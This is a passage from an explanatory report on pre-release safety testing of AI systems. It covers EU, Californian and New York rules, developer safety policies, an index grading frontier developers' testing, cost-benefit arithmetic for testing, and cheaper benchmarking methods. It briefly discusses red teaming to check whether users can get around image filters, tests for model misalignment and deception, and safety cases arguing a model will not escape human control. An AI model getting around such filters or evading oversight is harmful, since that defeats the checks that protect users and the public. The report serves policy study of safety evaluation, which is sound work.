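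Suppliers may also try a system on real people before selling it. The text of Article 2 on AGORA exempts ordinary testing before a product reaches the market from the Act, but not real-world trials. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out the conditions for these trials. The supplier must submit a plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to respond. In most cases, the plan is approved if the authority doesn't respond in time. A trial can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and the supplier must be able to reverse the system's decisions. A trial of the shop's credit agent on 2% of its customers would therefore need a plan, those customers' consent and an employee who can overturn a rejection.

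### Why the EU postponed its testing rules

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

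The main reason was a lack of technical standards telling suppliers in detail how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

Without standards, the shop would have to guess how much testing an authority would accept. But the delay leaves job applicants and borrowers without the protection of mandatory testing for another 16 months. Systems already on the market by the new date can stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. This grace period, which the Omnibus clarifies, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives suppliers a reason to release before the deadline. Raposo (2026),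 in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gained time.

The Omnibus also made some tests easier. It extended real-world trials to more products, including medical devices. A new article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act*, lets member states allow such trials for other products, including cars and aircraft. More companies may also use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where they strictly need it to detect bias. This removes one legal obstacle to realistic testing, though companies still have to obtain the data.

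Since 2 December 2026, a new rule has banned the supply of systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards. The rule doesn't mention a particular test, but a supplier needs to know whether users can get around its filters. Testers could break the law by producing the images, so the Omnibus notes that national law may permit red teaming for this purpose.

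### General-purpose models and the 20 business days

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk, although the developer can contest this. Article 55, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate such models with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Stress testing is therefore mandatory for these models, but the European Commission's *Recital 114* allows either internal or independent testers, so the Act itself doesn't guarantee outsiders a role.

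The duty has applied since August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion, far more than most of the tests would cost.

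The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) lists simulations among several acceptable methods, alongside red teaming and studies with human participants, so a signatory can choose other methods. It does ask signatories to test a model with tools and a scaffold that match its expected use. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies with the EU AI Act in some other way.

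The Code is unusually specific about resources. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, and they should have enough computing power for long runs and repetitions and enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods, but a signatory can argue that a particular test needs less. miclchen quotes AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, which says that substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days.

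Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The Code calls for giving evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. For a minor update, evaluators might only send questions and read the answers. For a big jump in capability, they would also see some of the model's internal signals. When the decision to release depends on their findings, they would get full access to the model's inner workings and the right to retrain it.

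The Code is also legally weaker than an official EU standard because it does not give companies that follow it a presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the central clause, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

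SB 53 is a disclosure law. A developer that doesn't promise outside testing in its framework could report that none took place and still comply. But if it promises to test whether every model can help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer can weaken its promise by publishing a revised framework and explaining the change. The maximum fine is about half the price of the $1.9 million biology trial, so it gives a large company little financial reason to run expensive tests, though bad publicity may matter more.

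The law covers some risks that arise before release. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law. The version legislators first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed version instead relies mainly on developers publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services.

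Also in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. A court could strike down a state law or Congress could override it, but an executive order can't repeal it.

### The US government's part in releases

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements give the center access to major new models before and after release, but they don't guarantee its experts 20 business days of access or require developers to wait for the center's approval.

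In June 2026 the government went much further and made Anthropic cut off every customer's access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* describes the measure against Fable as export controls. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days. OpenAI had shown the government its GPT-5.6 models before their launch and, at the government's request, limited the preview to about 20 government-approved organisations.

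OpenAI called the restriction temporary and said it didn't want government-controlled access to become the norm. It was working with the White House on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Until such a process exists, a developer can't know in advance which tests would satisfy the government or how long to allow for them. A staged release also helps outside testers only if they are approved users.

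### What developers promise

Many of the tests in the new laws began as company promises. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and four more joined later. METR compared the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine companies said when they would stop a release, and eight said when they would halt development. Nine addressed how often to test, but only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities, without which a test can miss a danger.

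Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model that reaches the "High" capability level needs sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. xAI used looser wording, describing measures that it "may utilize".

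All twelve policies included some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or outside experts, and all allowed for later changes. A company can therefore lower its own standard when a test becomes inconvenient. SB 53 requires the company to publish such a change, and the state can enforce the old standard until it does.

### How the rules handle cost

Legislators protect small companies mainly through thresholds based on a company's size or a model's training. The refund shop trains no frontier model and has far less than $500 million in revenue, so neither state law applies to it. The thresholds are simple to apply, but size and training are poor guides to how much harm a particular product can do. A small firm can build a dangerous agent on someone else's model without crossing any of them.

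The EU's high-risk rules apply to small suppliers too, but the Omnibus lightens some of their duties. All small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified quality management system, which only the smallest firms could use before. They and slightly larger "small mid-caps" also get priority access to the AI Office's regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test systems under official supervision. Small suppliers must still test their systems. If the shop's credit agent is high-risk, it has to meet the same requirements for accuracy and resistance to attack as a large bank's.

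Official estimates of the cost of compliance depend on what they include. A study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the proposed requirements would cost €29,277 for an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The largest item was robustness and accuracy, at €10,733. After excluding work that companies would do anyway, the Commission expected an extra cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a higher estimate to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems.

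The €10,733 would pay for about two weeks of one skilled tester's time at the $150 an hour that METR assumes. That may be enough to test a simple credit-scoring program whose errors are easy to count. It wouldn't pay for three people to attack an agent for a week, and a biology trial costs far more. The 2021 estimate also predates modern agents, so it is a poor guide to the cost of testing one realistically.

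### Banks and automated vehicles

In other industries, a regulator sets the test and acts on the result. Every year the US Federal Reserve estimates how much money large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The 22 banks in the test would have lost more than $550 billion in total, but all would have kept more than the minimum capital. The results help set how much extra capital each bank must hold, and a bank that falls short faces limits on its dividends and bonuses.

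The Federal Reserve runs bank stress tests with its own models, using detailed data that the banks must supply. The banks pay to prepare that data, and fees from the largest banks cover the cost of their supervision. An AI developer, by contrast, usually chooses its own tests, keeps the production data and decides what to do about a bad result.

A bank that knows the model behind its stress test can arrange its business to do well on the test without becoming safer, much as an AI model can score well on questions it has seen in training. Banks complained that the Federal Reserve's models were secret and the results hard to predict. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on the scenarios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the plan and warned that it would weaken the tests.

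The EU's approval process for fully automated vehicles is closer to a test before release. Under a 2022 regulation, a manufacturer must convince a national authority that its driving system is safe before selling it. The authority, or a technical service working for it, examines the manufacturer's safety analysis and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer pays for the tests and the approval.

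The regulation suggests a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of driving. By the 3/p rule, showing this on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Manufacturers may therefore use simulation for part of the evidence, but they must first show the simulator is credible by comparing its results with physical tests. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it checked its replay forecasts against real failure rates, but no AI law requires other developers to do so.

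Vehicle rules are much looser in the United States, where manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. California also requires permits to test and operate automated vehicles, and proof that a company can pay $5 million in damages. The proof of funds ensures there is money for victims if the tests miss something, but it doesn't govern how a company tests.

Both comparisons have limits. Regulators have long experience with loan defaults and car crashes but no similar record for a model that might help somebody make a virus, and a simulator can't be checked against disasters that have never happened.

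### A minimum testing period or an accepted safety case

One proposal would turn the Code's 20 business days into a fixed minimum. Evaluators could then plan their work, and no developer would lose customers to a rival that gave evaluators less time. AI Futures Notes objects to delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. During the delay, the company could still use the model to build a stronger one, and outsiders would know less about what AI can do.

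The reply is to require the minimum period before wide internal use, since internal use can be dangerous too. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that thieves can steal even an unused model. An earlier period would meet much of the objection, but it would be harder to enforce, since outsiders can see when a product launches but not when staff start using a model. A fixed number of days would also be needlessly long for a minor update and far too short for an eight-week laboratory trial, so the rule would need exceptions.

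The other proposal is to allow a release only after independent auditors accept a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If they reject it, the developer must stop until it has addressed their concerns. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, and a rushed or underfunded test would delay the release because its results wouldn't convince the auditors.

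Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements under great pressure to approve, and companies could continue acting dangerously with official approval. Westover also thinks the safety check would come too late, and suggests stopgaps such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

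Supporters can reply that the rule is meant to make auditors refuse when nobody can make a convincing case. Whether they would refuse depends on who appoints and pays them. An auditor chosen by the developer risks losing its next contract if it says no. Large banks pay for the Federal Reserve's supervision but can't choose a more lenient supervisor. AI auditors could work the same way. That would protect their independence, but the science needed to make a convincing case would still be missing.

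## Do companies skip these tests, and is cost the reason?

Because the law leaves most testing decisions to companies, outsiders usually learn what a company tested from its own reports. When they find no mention of a test, they may conclude that the company skipped it. But people use "skipping" for several different things, and each takes different evidence to establish:

- A company runs no test. Silence can't prove this. Proof takes an admission, internal documents, a whistleblower or an inspector who can see the records.
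- It tests less than before. Its reports on successive models can show this, although the company may have dropped a test that no longer revealed anything.
- It tests too late. Outsiders need to know when the test ended and when the model could first do harm, which may be the day staff started using it.
- It tests but doesn't publish. This usually comes out only if the company publishes later or an outside tester confirms the work.

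When the refund shop rents a model, it can ask the developer for any unpublished results on how the model handles forged documents. If the developer never tested this, the shop has to find out for itself.

### What frontier developers report

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven outside experts graded them. Its entries on each company's main model show which tests the company has described in public or in a survey:

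| Developer and model | Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | Outside testers before release | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | British AI Security Institute | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, misalignment | Five named organisations and further red-teamers | C+ |
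| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Three named organisations | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, misalignment | Eight named organisations | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, deception and manipulation | Not specified | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details given | None commissioned | F |
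| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None mentioned | None mentioned | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None mentioned | None mentioned | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None mentioned | None mentioned | F |

The experts could weight the evidence as they liked, so the grades partly reflect their judgement. The entries are more useful here than the grades.

Z.ai is the only one of the bottom four to admit an omission, telling the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. It apparently tested the model itself, since the index lists the released version as the one in its final round of safety evaluations, but it gave no details of that round. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. The institute warns that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

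Silence from the Chinese developers is especially hard to interpret. China's binding rules for generative AI services include security assessments before release, and regulators refer to a national standard when they judge compliance. But no binding national rule covers frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. DeepSeek and Alibaba have presumably tested for what their regulators ask about, but it is unknown whether they also test for the dangers in the table.

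Some companies' results differ from those in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition of the index, from late 2025. That edition found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, so Meta has since improved, or at least become more open. Z.ai worked with a Chinese government research academy on safety evaluations of its earlier model, GLM-4.6, but commissioned nobody for GLM-5, which is good evidence of less outside testing. xAI said that unnamed outside testers had more than five weeks with Grok 4. It then didn't respond to the 2026 survey, and its report on Grok 4.1 doesn't specify any outside testers, so it may have stopped the testing or only stopped disclosing it.

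The leading companies have gaps as well. None of the nine reported a controlled trial of whether its current main model helps people cause harm. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, but for Opus 4.7 it relied on red teaming, long tasks and tests of knowledge. This reduced testing may be defensible, because Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed, so another trial might have added little. For all nine companies, the index also found no mention of independent experts checking the company's own dangerous-capability tests and its interpretation of them.

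The clearest evidence of late testing came from OpenAI, which told the institute that outside tests were finished only after a period of broad internal use. It had given the same answer about GPT-5 for the previous edition of the index. The delay matters because, as earlier accidents showed, a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. But OpenAI was the only company in the 2026 index to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use. An index based on disclosure can make the most candid company look the worst, and OpenAI's rivals may have done no better.

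### Late and partial safety reports

In 2025, Google and xAI each released a well-known model before publishing its safety report. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in late March and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report about six weeks later. Until then, customers had no safety report to consult when deciding whether to use the models.

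A company can test a model on time and still publish the report late. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished with Grok 4 before broad internal use. If so, only the report was late. Google's outside testers had three to five weeks of continuous access, but the version named in their entry is a preview dated 6 May. Unless Google also had earlier versions tested, that testing came late for anyone who had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro since March.

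The gaps in the Chinese record are different because some reports never appeared. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1, and the 2026 index found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for V4. The gap matters more because both models are open-weight, so DeepSeek can't recall them.

A published report can also be incomplete. Bowen and colleagues checked whether companies reported both what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards and whether the safeguards work. They found that most companies reported only one. Anthropic had described the abilities of versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refuse, but not how well the finished safeguards worked. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the finished model.

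The researchers then tested four models to show why it matters to measure both what a model knows and whether it complies with dangerous requests. Two of them, GPT-4o and o1, each answered 70–75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report on knowledge alone would have made the two models look equally risky. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and they had no access to versions without safeguards.

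Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap in the use of shared benchmarks. Nearly all leading developers publish results on the same capability benchmarks, but most entries for safety and responsibility benchmarks are empty. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these safety and responsibility benchmarks. The report notes that developers do test internally but seldom disclose the results in a comparable form. It also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' openness, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

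There is therefore much better evidence that companies test partially, late or without publishing the results than that they don't test at all, partly because outsiders can tell when a report hasn't been published but usually can't tell whether a test was run.

### What deployers report

Organisations that deploy AI rarely publish safety reports, so most of the evidence about them comes from surveys. One widely used figure is the share of organisations that actively monitor the AI systems they use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), a paper that argues for independent testing, puts it at less than half overall and only 9% among small firms.

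Both figures come from Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), which puts the overall share at 48%. The survey ran in April and May 2025. More than 350 people took part, according to Lorica in the podcast episode *2025 AI Governance Survey*. Pacific AI, which announced the results in *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps Between AI Ambition and Operational Readiness* (2025), is a healthcare AI governance company, so it has a commercial interest in other companies' governance gaps.

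The 48% figure refers to monitoring systems for accuracy, misuse and drift (a gradual change in how well they work) while they are in use. It doesn't show how many companies run stress tests before launch. The refund shop could count as monitoring its agent if somebody reads a few complaints each week, even if nobody ever tested whether the agent could be cheated.

The 9% figure for small firms needs even more care. Only 30% of all the organisations had put a generative AI system into production, fewer than the 48% who monitor, so the monitoring question must have covered other kinds of AI too, or only some of the respondents. Only 4% of small firms had several generative systems running, compared with 19% of large ones. If the 9% is a share of all small firms, many of the other 91% may have had nothing to monitor. The figure is also easy to confuse with another 9% that Williams and Scurrell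 cite in the same passage from a different study, the share of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration that have a plan for surveillance after release.

The surveys disagree about what holds companies back. In the Gradient Flow survey, the most common barrier to governance was pressure to ship quickly, which 45% of respondents named. Among technical leaders it was 56%. Stanford HAI reports a different ranking from a 2025 survey with the consultancy McKinsey, which polled business leaders in several regions but not in China. It asked about the main obstacles to responsible AI measures in general:

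| Obstacle | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Resistance within the organisation | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of support from executives | 16% | 14% |

Time pressure isn't among the obstacles in these results, so they can't show whether it matters more than money. "Resources" may also include staff time, and the measures in question include hiring and legal advice. The answers suggest that budgets are a common problem for deployers, but they don't show that a given company would have run a stress test if it had been cheaper.

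The same survey gives some reason to doubt that responsible AI always slows companies down. 16% of respondents said their policies had increased the time it took to bring products to market, but 19% said their policies had reduced it. These are managers' impressions of their own policies, and a policy is much less work than a long test.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot shows the practical difficulties more directly. In 2025 it paired 17 organisations that had built generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing companies. Two of its main lessons were that nobody should expect to have the right test data at the start, and that each application's context determines which risks are worth testing. The refund shop would face both problems, since no standard benchmark contains its refund policy or its customers' habits. But the participants had chosen to be tested, so their experience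 can't show why other companies don't test at all.

### When does a test pay for the company?

A simple rule shows how cost could influence these decisions. A company gains financially from a test if:

d·L > C + D

Here d is the chance that the test prevents a failure, and L is what that failure would cost the company. C is the cost of the test, and D is the cost of any delay. The test prevents a failure only if the fault exists, the testers find it and the company fixes it. If there is a 20% chance of a serious fault and a 50% chance that the testers would find it, d is at most 10%.

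Consider an imaginary developer that earns $17 billion a quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would bring in 5% of that revenue, delaying it by two weeks costs about $130 million. That is nearly 70 times the price of the $1.9 million biology trial. The table applies the rule to this developer and to the refund shop. The values of d and L are invented for illustration, and euros and dollars count as equal:

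| Case | d | L | Expected benefit (d·L) | Bill (C) | Delay (D) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, test delays the release by two weeks | 5% | $1 billion | $50 million | $2 million | $130 million | No |
| Developer, same test with no delay | 5% | $1 billion | $50 million | $2 million | $0 | Yes |
| Shop, replay of 5,000 conversations | 30% | $60,000 | $18,000 | $500 | $2,000 | Yes |
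| Shop, three attackers for a week | 10% | $40,000 | $4,000 | $18,000 | $0 | No |

The developer's decision depends almost entirely on whether the test delays the release. If it does, the test makes financial sense only if d is above 13%. If it doesn't, d only needs to be just over 0.2%. Halving the price of the test would save $1 million but wouldn't change the decision in either case.

The $130 million is the loss if the developer never recovers the revenue. If most customers keep paying for the old model and switch two weeks later, the loss might be a fifth as large, about $26 million, and the test would be worth its cost. If a rival launches in those two weeks and keeps the customers, the loss could be much larger than $130 million.

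For the shop, price alone can be a reason to skip the test. The $60,000 is three months of the wrong refunds described earlier, and the $40,000 is roughly what the shop would lose if somebody posted the forged note online. A week of attacks costs more than the shop can expect to save, even if the testing causes no delay. But one attacker for one day would cost about $1,200. If that gave a 5% chance of preventing the $40,000 loss, it would save $2,000 on average. A sensible small company might therefore run a shorter test instead of skipping it.

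The rule leaves out harm to other people. Suppose the developer's failure would also cost outsiders $10 billion. The test's expected benefit to everyone would then be 5% of $11 billion, or $550 million, far more than the $132 million that the test and the delay cost the company. The developer would still lose money by testing. The cost to society is also lower than $132 million, because some of the developer's lost revenue goes to its rivals.

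Lawsuits and fines can turn harm to others into a loss for the company. The index mentions a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety and a growing number of wrongful-death claims against AI companies. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), people who expect AI to be safe point to civil or criminal liability as a reason for companies to take care. Liability works only if the victims can trace the harm to the model and the company can afford to pay. Both are doubtful if a model helps somebody start an epidemic.

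A test can bring benefits besides preventing a failure. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 360 people at organisations with at least 250 employees. Those whose organisations regularly audited and assessed their AI systems were over three times as likely to report getting high value from generative AI. The survey can't show whether assessment improves the systems or whether well-run companies are better both at assessing AI and at getting value from it.

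### Is it the money?

The rule shows what would be profitable, not how companies actually decide. For that, the possible reasons have to be compared with the record.

The price of testing explains little of the difference between frontier developers. Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest companies, has the same failing grade for risk assessment as the much smaller DeepSeek. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic uses a 1,507-task version to assess hacking risk, but Z.ai presented its score as a measure of skill, and according to the index the score had nothing to do with a risk assessment. Z.ai had already paid to run the test. To use it for assessing risk, the company would still have needed people to work out what the score meant for misuse, but it would not have faced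 another large computing bill.

Money better explains why even the leading companies skip some tests, such as trials with human participants. It is still only a partial explanation, because the price of the biology trial is tiny compared with these companies' revenue. But waiting for the trial's eight weeks of laboratory work would cost a developer more than $500 million, at the illustrative rate of $65 million a week.

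Cost is a stronger reason for small deployers to skip these tests, because they have less to lose from a failure and a few days of skilled work can cost more than the fault it might prevent. Survey respondents also cited budgets, although more of them cited gaps in knowledge. The two are hard to separate, because a company with enough money can hire people who know how to test.

### Missing skills, missing duties and doubts about the tests

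A lack of skill or data can't explain much of the skipped testing at the largest developers, which have users, engineers and specialised safety teams. It better explains why deployers skip tests, as the Singapore pilot and the survey answers suggest. A company may also not know that it should test. The refund shop's owner might assume that the developer's safety report covers the refund agent, even though the developer has never seen the shop's policy or payment system.

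Some of the evidence is consistent with companies skipping these tests because no law requires them. China requires its developers to carry out security assessments for certain purposes but doesn't require tests for frontier risks, and three of the four failing grades for risk assessment went to Chinese developers. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that across the industry, without a common regulatory minimum, a few motivated companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards.

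Mistral is limited evidence on whether companies skip these tests when the law requires them. It is based in the European Union, which requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, and it has the lowest overall score in the 2026 index. But the European Commission could not enforce that requirement until two months after evidence collection for the index ended. The EU's rules also require documentation rather than a public report of every test, so Mistral could have complied without leaving any public evidence to include in the index.

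From 2028, a new Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to examine whether they have complied with its requirements for their safety frameworks. The 2026 index found no independent review of any company's own safety evaluations. If such reviews become normal among the companies the law covers and remain rare elsewhere, that will be strong evidence that the lack of a legal requirement mattered.

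Companies may also doubt, with good reason, that the tests reveal enough to be worth running. Anthropic reports that its newest models have solved nearly all of the contest-style hacking challenges it used, so those tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The index's reviewers pointed out that serious harm occurs in real use despite good benchmark results. A less informative test has a smaller d in the rule, and a company can reasonably drop it.

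But doubt about one test is a reason to replace it, and Anthropic responded by looking for new measures. If a company publishes neither the old tests nor any new ones, outsiders have no sign that doubt was the reason. Developers also have an incentive to doubt tests that would delay a release, so a company that cites doubt is more convincing if it explains which evidence it would accept instead.

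### Speed and competition

Competition has changed what companies promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for instance, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider a pause under certain conditions, including its rivals' behaviour. A company would have no reason to add such a condition unless it expected to lose something by waiting.

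Investors add to the pressure. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and notes that the leading developers have to outpace competitors to profit from that investment. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that depend on steadily better models.

This evidence is about pausing and spending, so it bears on testing only indirectly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete hardest at the frontier and also report the most tests in the table, which suggests that competition does not simply drive out testing. They may test more because they have more money, face more scrutiny or build more dangerous models. Competition seems to affect when they test and how long they will wait more than whether they test. The short testing windows fit that pattern, as does the fact that OpenAI's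 outside testers finished after broad internal use.

Developers sometimes delay a release for safety testing, though. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests because it thought the model's hacking abilities might reach the highest level in its risk framework, Axios reported when the model came out.

OpenAI ran the tests and delayed the release because of an unwelcome result, although the delay probably cost far more than the tests did. This is the best evidence that developers don't always put speed first. It also shows that testing can affect a release even when no law requires the company to wait.

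### What would show the effect of cost

No known study isolates the effect of cost on companies' testing. The index compares companies that also differ in staff, legal duties and openness as well as wealth, and the surveys collect people's opinions about obstacles. A company may also blame its budget for skipped tests when the real reason is its launch date, because a lack of money sounds more acceptable.

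A government could run an experiment to help settle whether cost is why companies skip these tests. It could offer free stress tests to a random half of the small AI deployers that apply for help, and only written guidance to the rest. If many more companies in the first group tested their systems before launch, that would suggest price is an important obstacle. If many turned down the free tests because they couldn't wait for the results, delay would be the better explanation.

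There are too few frontier developers for an experiment that assigns them to groups. Researchers could instead study what happens when there is a change in how much waiting disadvantages a developer. For example, a legal minimum testing period would make rivals wait too. If developers then ran more and longer tests than the law required, competition had probably been holding them back. If they did only what the law required, the earlier lack of a legal requirement would look more important.

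## Can the tests be made cheaper and still find what matters?

If price stops some companies from testing, cheaper tests could help, as long as they still find the failures that matter. How much a tester can save depends on what the test is for. Comparing several models to see which is better can take a tiny fraction of the usual runs, but measuring how often one model does something dangerous takes many more, and some well-known shortcuts are little use for it.

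### Fewer test cases

Many benchmark cases don't help show which model is better, because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails them. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) proposes a shorter version of HELM, a large collection of language tests. Every model first takes a small test, and only the better ones take a longer one, since few people care whether a poor model ranks 25th or 40th. The resulting ranks stayed very close to those from the full HELM, with up to 200 times less computing.

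*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that testing agents can be made only 2 to 3.5 times cheaper, because agent benchmarks have dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and each remaining task is still a long run. The figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, which proposes giving a new agent only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. A typical agent's run through six benchmarks costs $723, and this method would save about $447 of that. The rankings of agents held up in every check, with correlations of at least 0.90 for the best way of choosing tasks. Predictions of the actual scores were much less accurate, and in one check the short test explained only 54% of the variation between agents.

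A smaller test can rank models correctly without showing how often they fail. Suppose the refund shop tries three models on 1,000 requests, and all three pay wrong refunds on the same 50. Model A also fails on 5 other requests, model B on 10 and model C on 15, with no overlap. A tester who ran only those 30 requests would rank the models correctly but miss the 50 shared failures, and wouldn't learn that even the best model fails 5.5% of the time.

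Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, estimated how hard each test case is and how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones, then gave each new model the most informative cases. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 cases were enough to rank unseen models with a correlation of 0.91. Three other benchmarks needed 80% to 95% fewer cases, and on the last two, random selection worked about as well or better. For their fixed short tests, they first discarded cases on which practically all models behaved alike. That makes sense for ranking models, but a safety tester needs to keep a request if every model gives dangerous help with it.

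The agent method has a similar weakness because it drops the tasks that few earlier agents could solve. If a new agent is the first that can take over a company network, a test without that task can't reveal that ability. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* itself calls the method inappropriate for claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after a big jump in ability.

Random selection is often a good compromise. On AIR-Bench, 38 random cases ranked the models almost as well as 38 chosen ones (0.93 against 0.94), and a random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. With only 38 cases, though, that estimate could be off by 16 percentage points either way.

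### Stopping early

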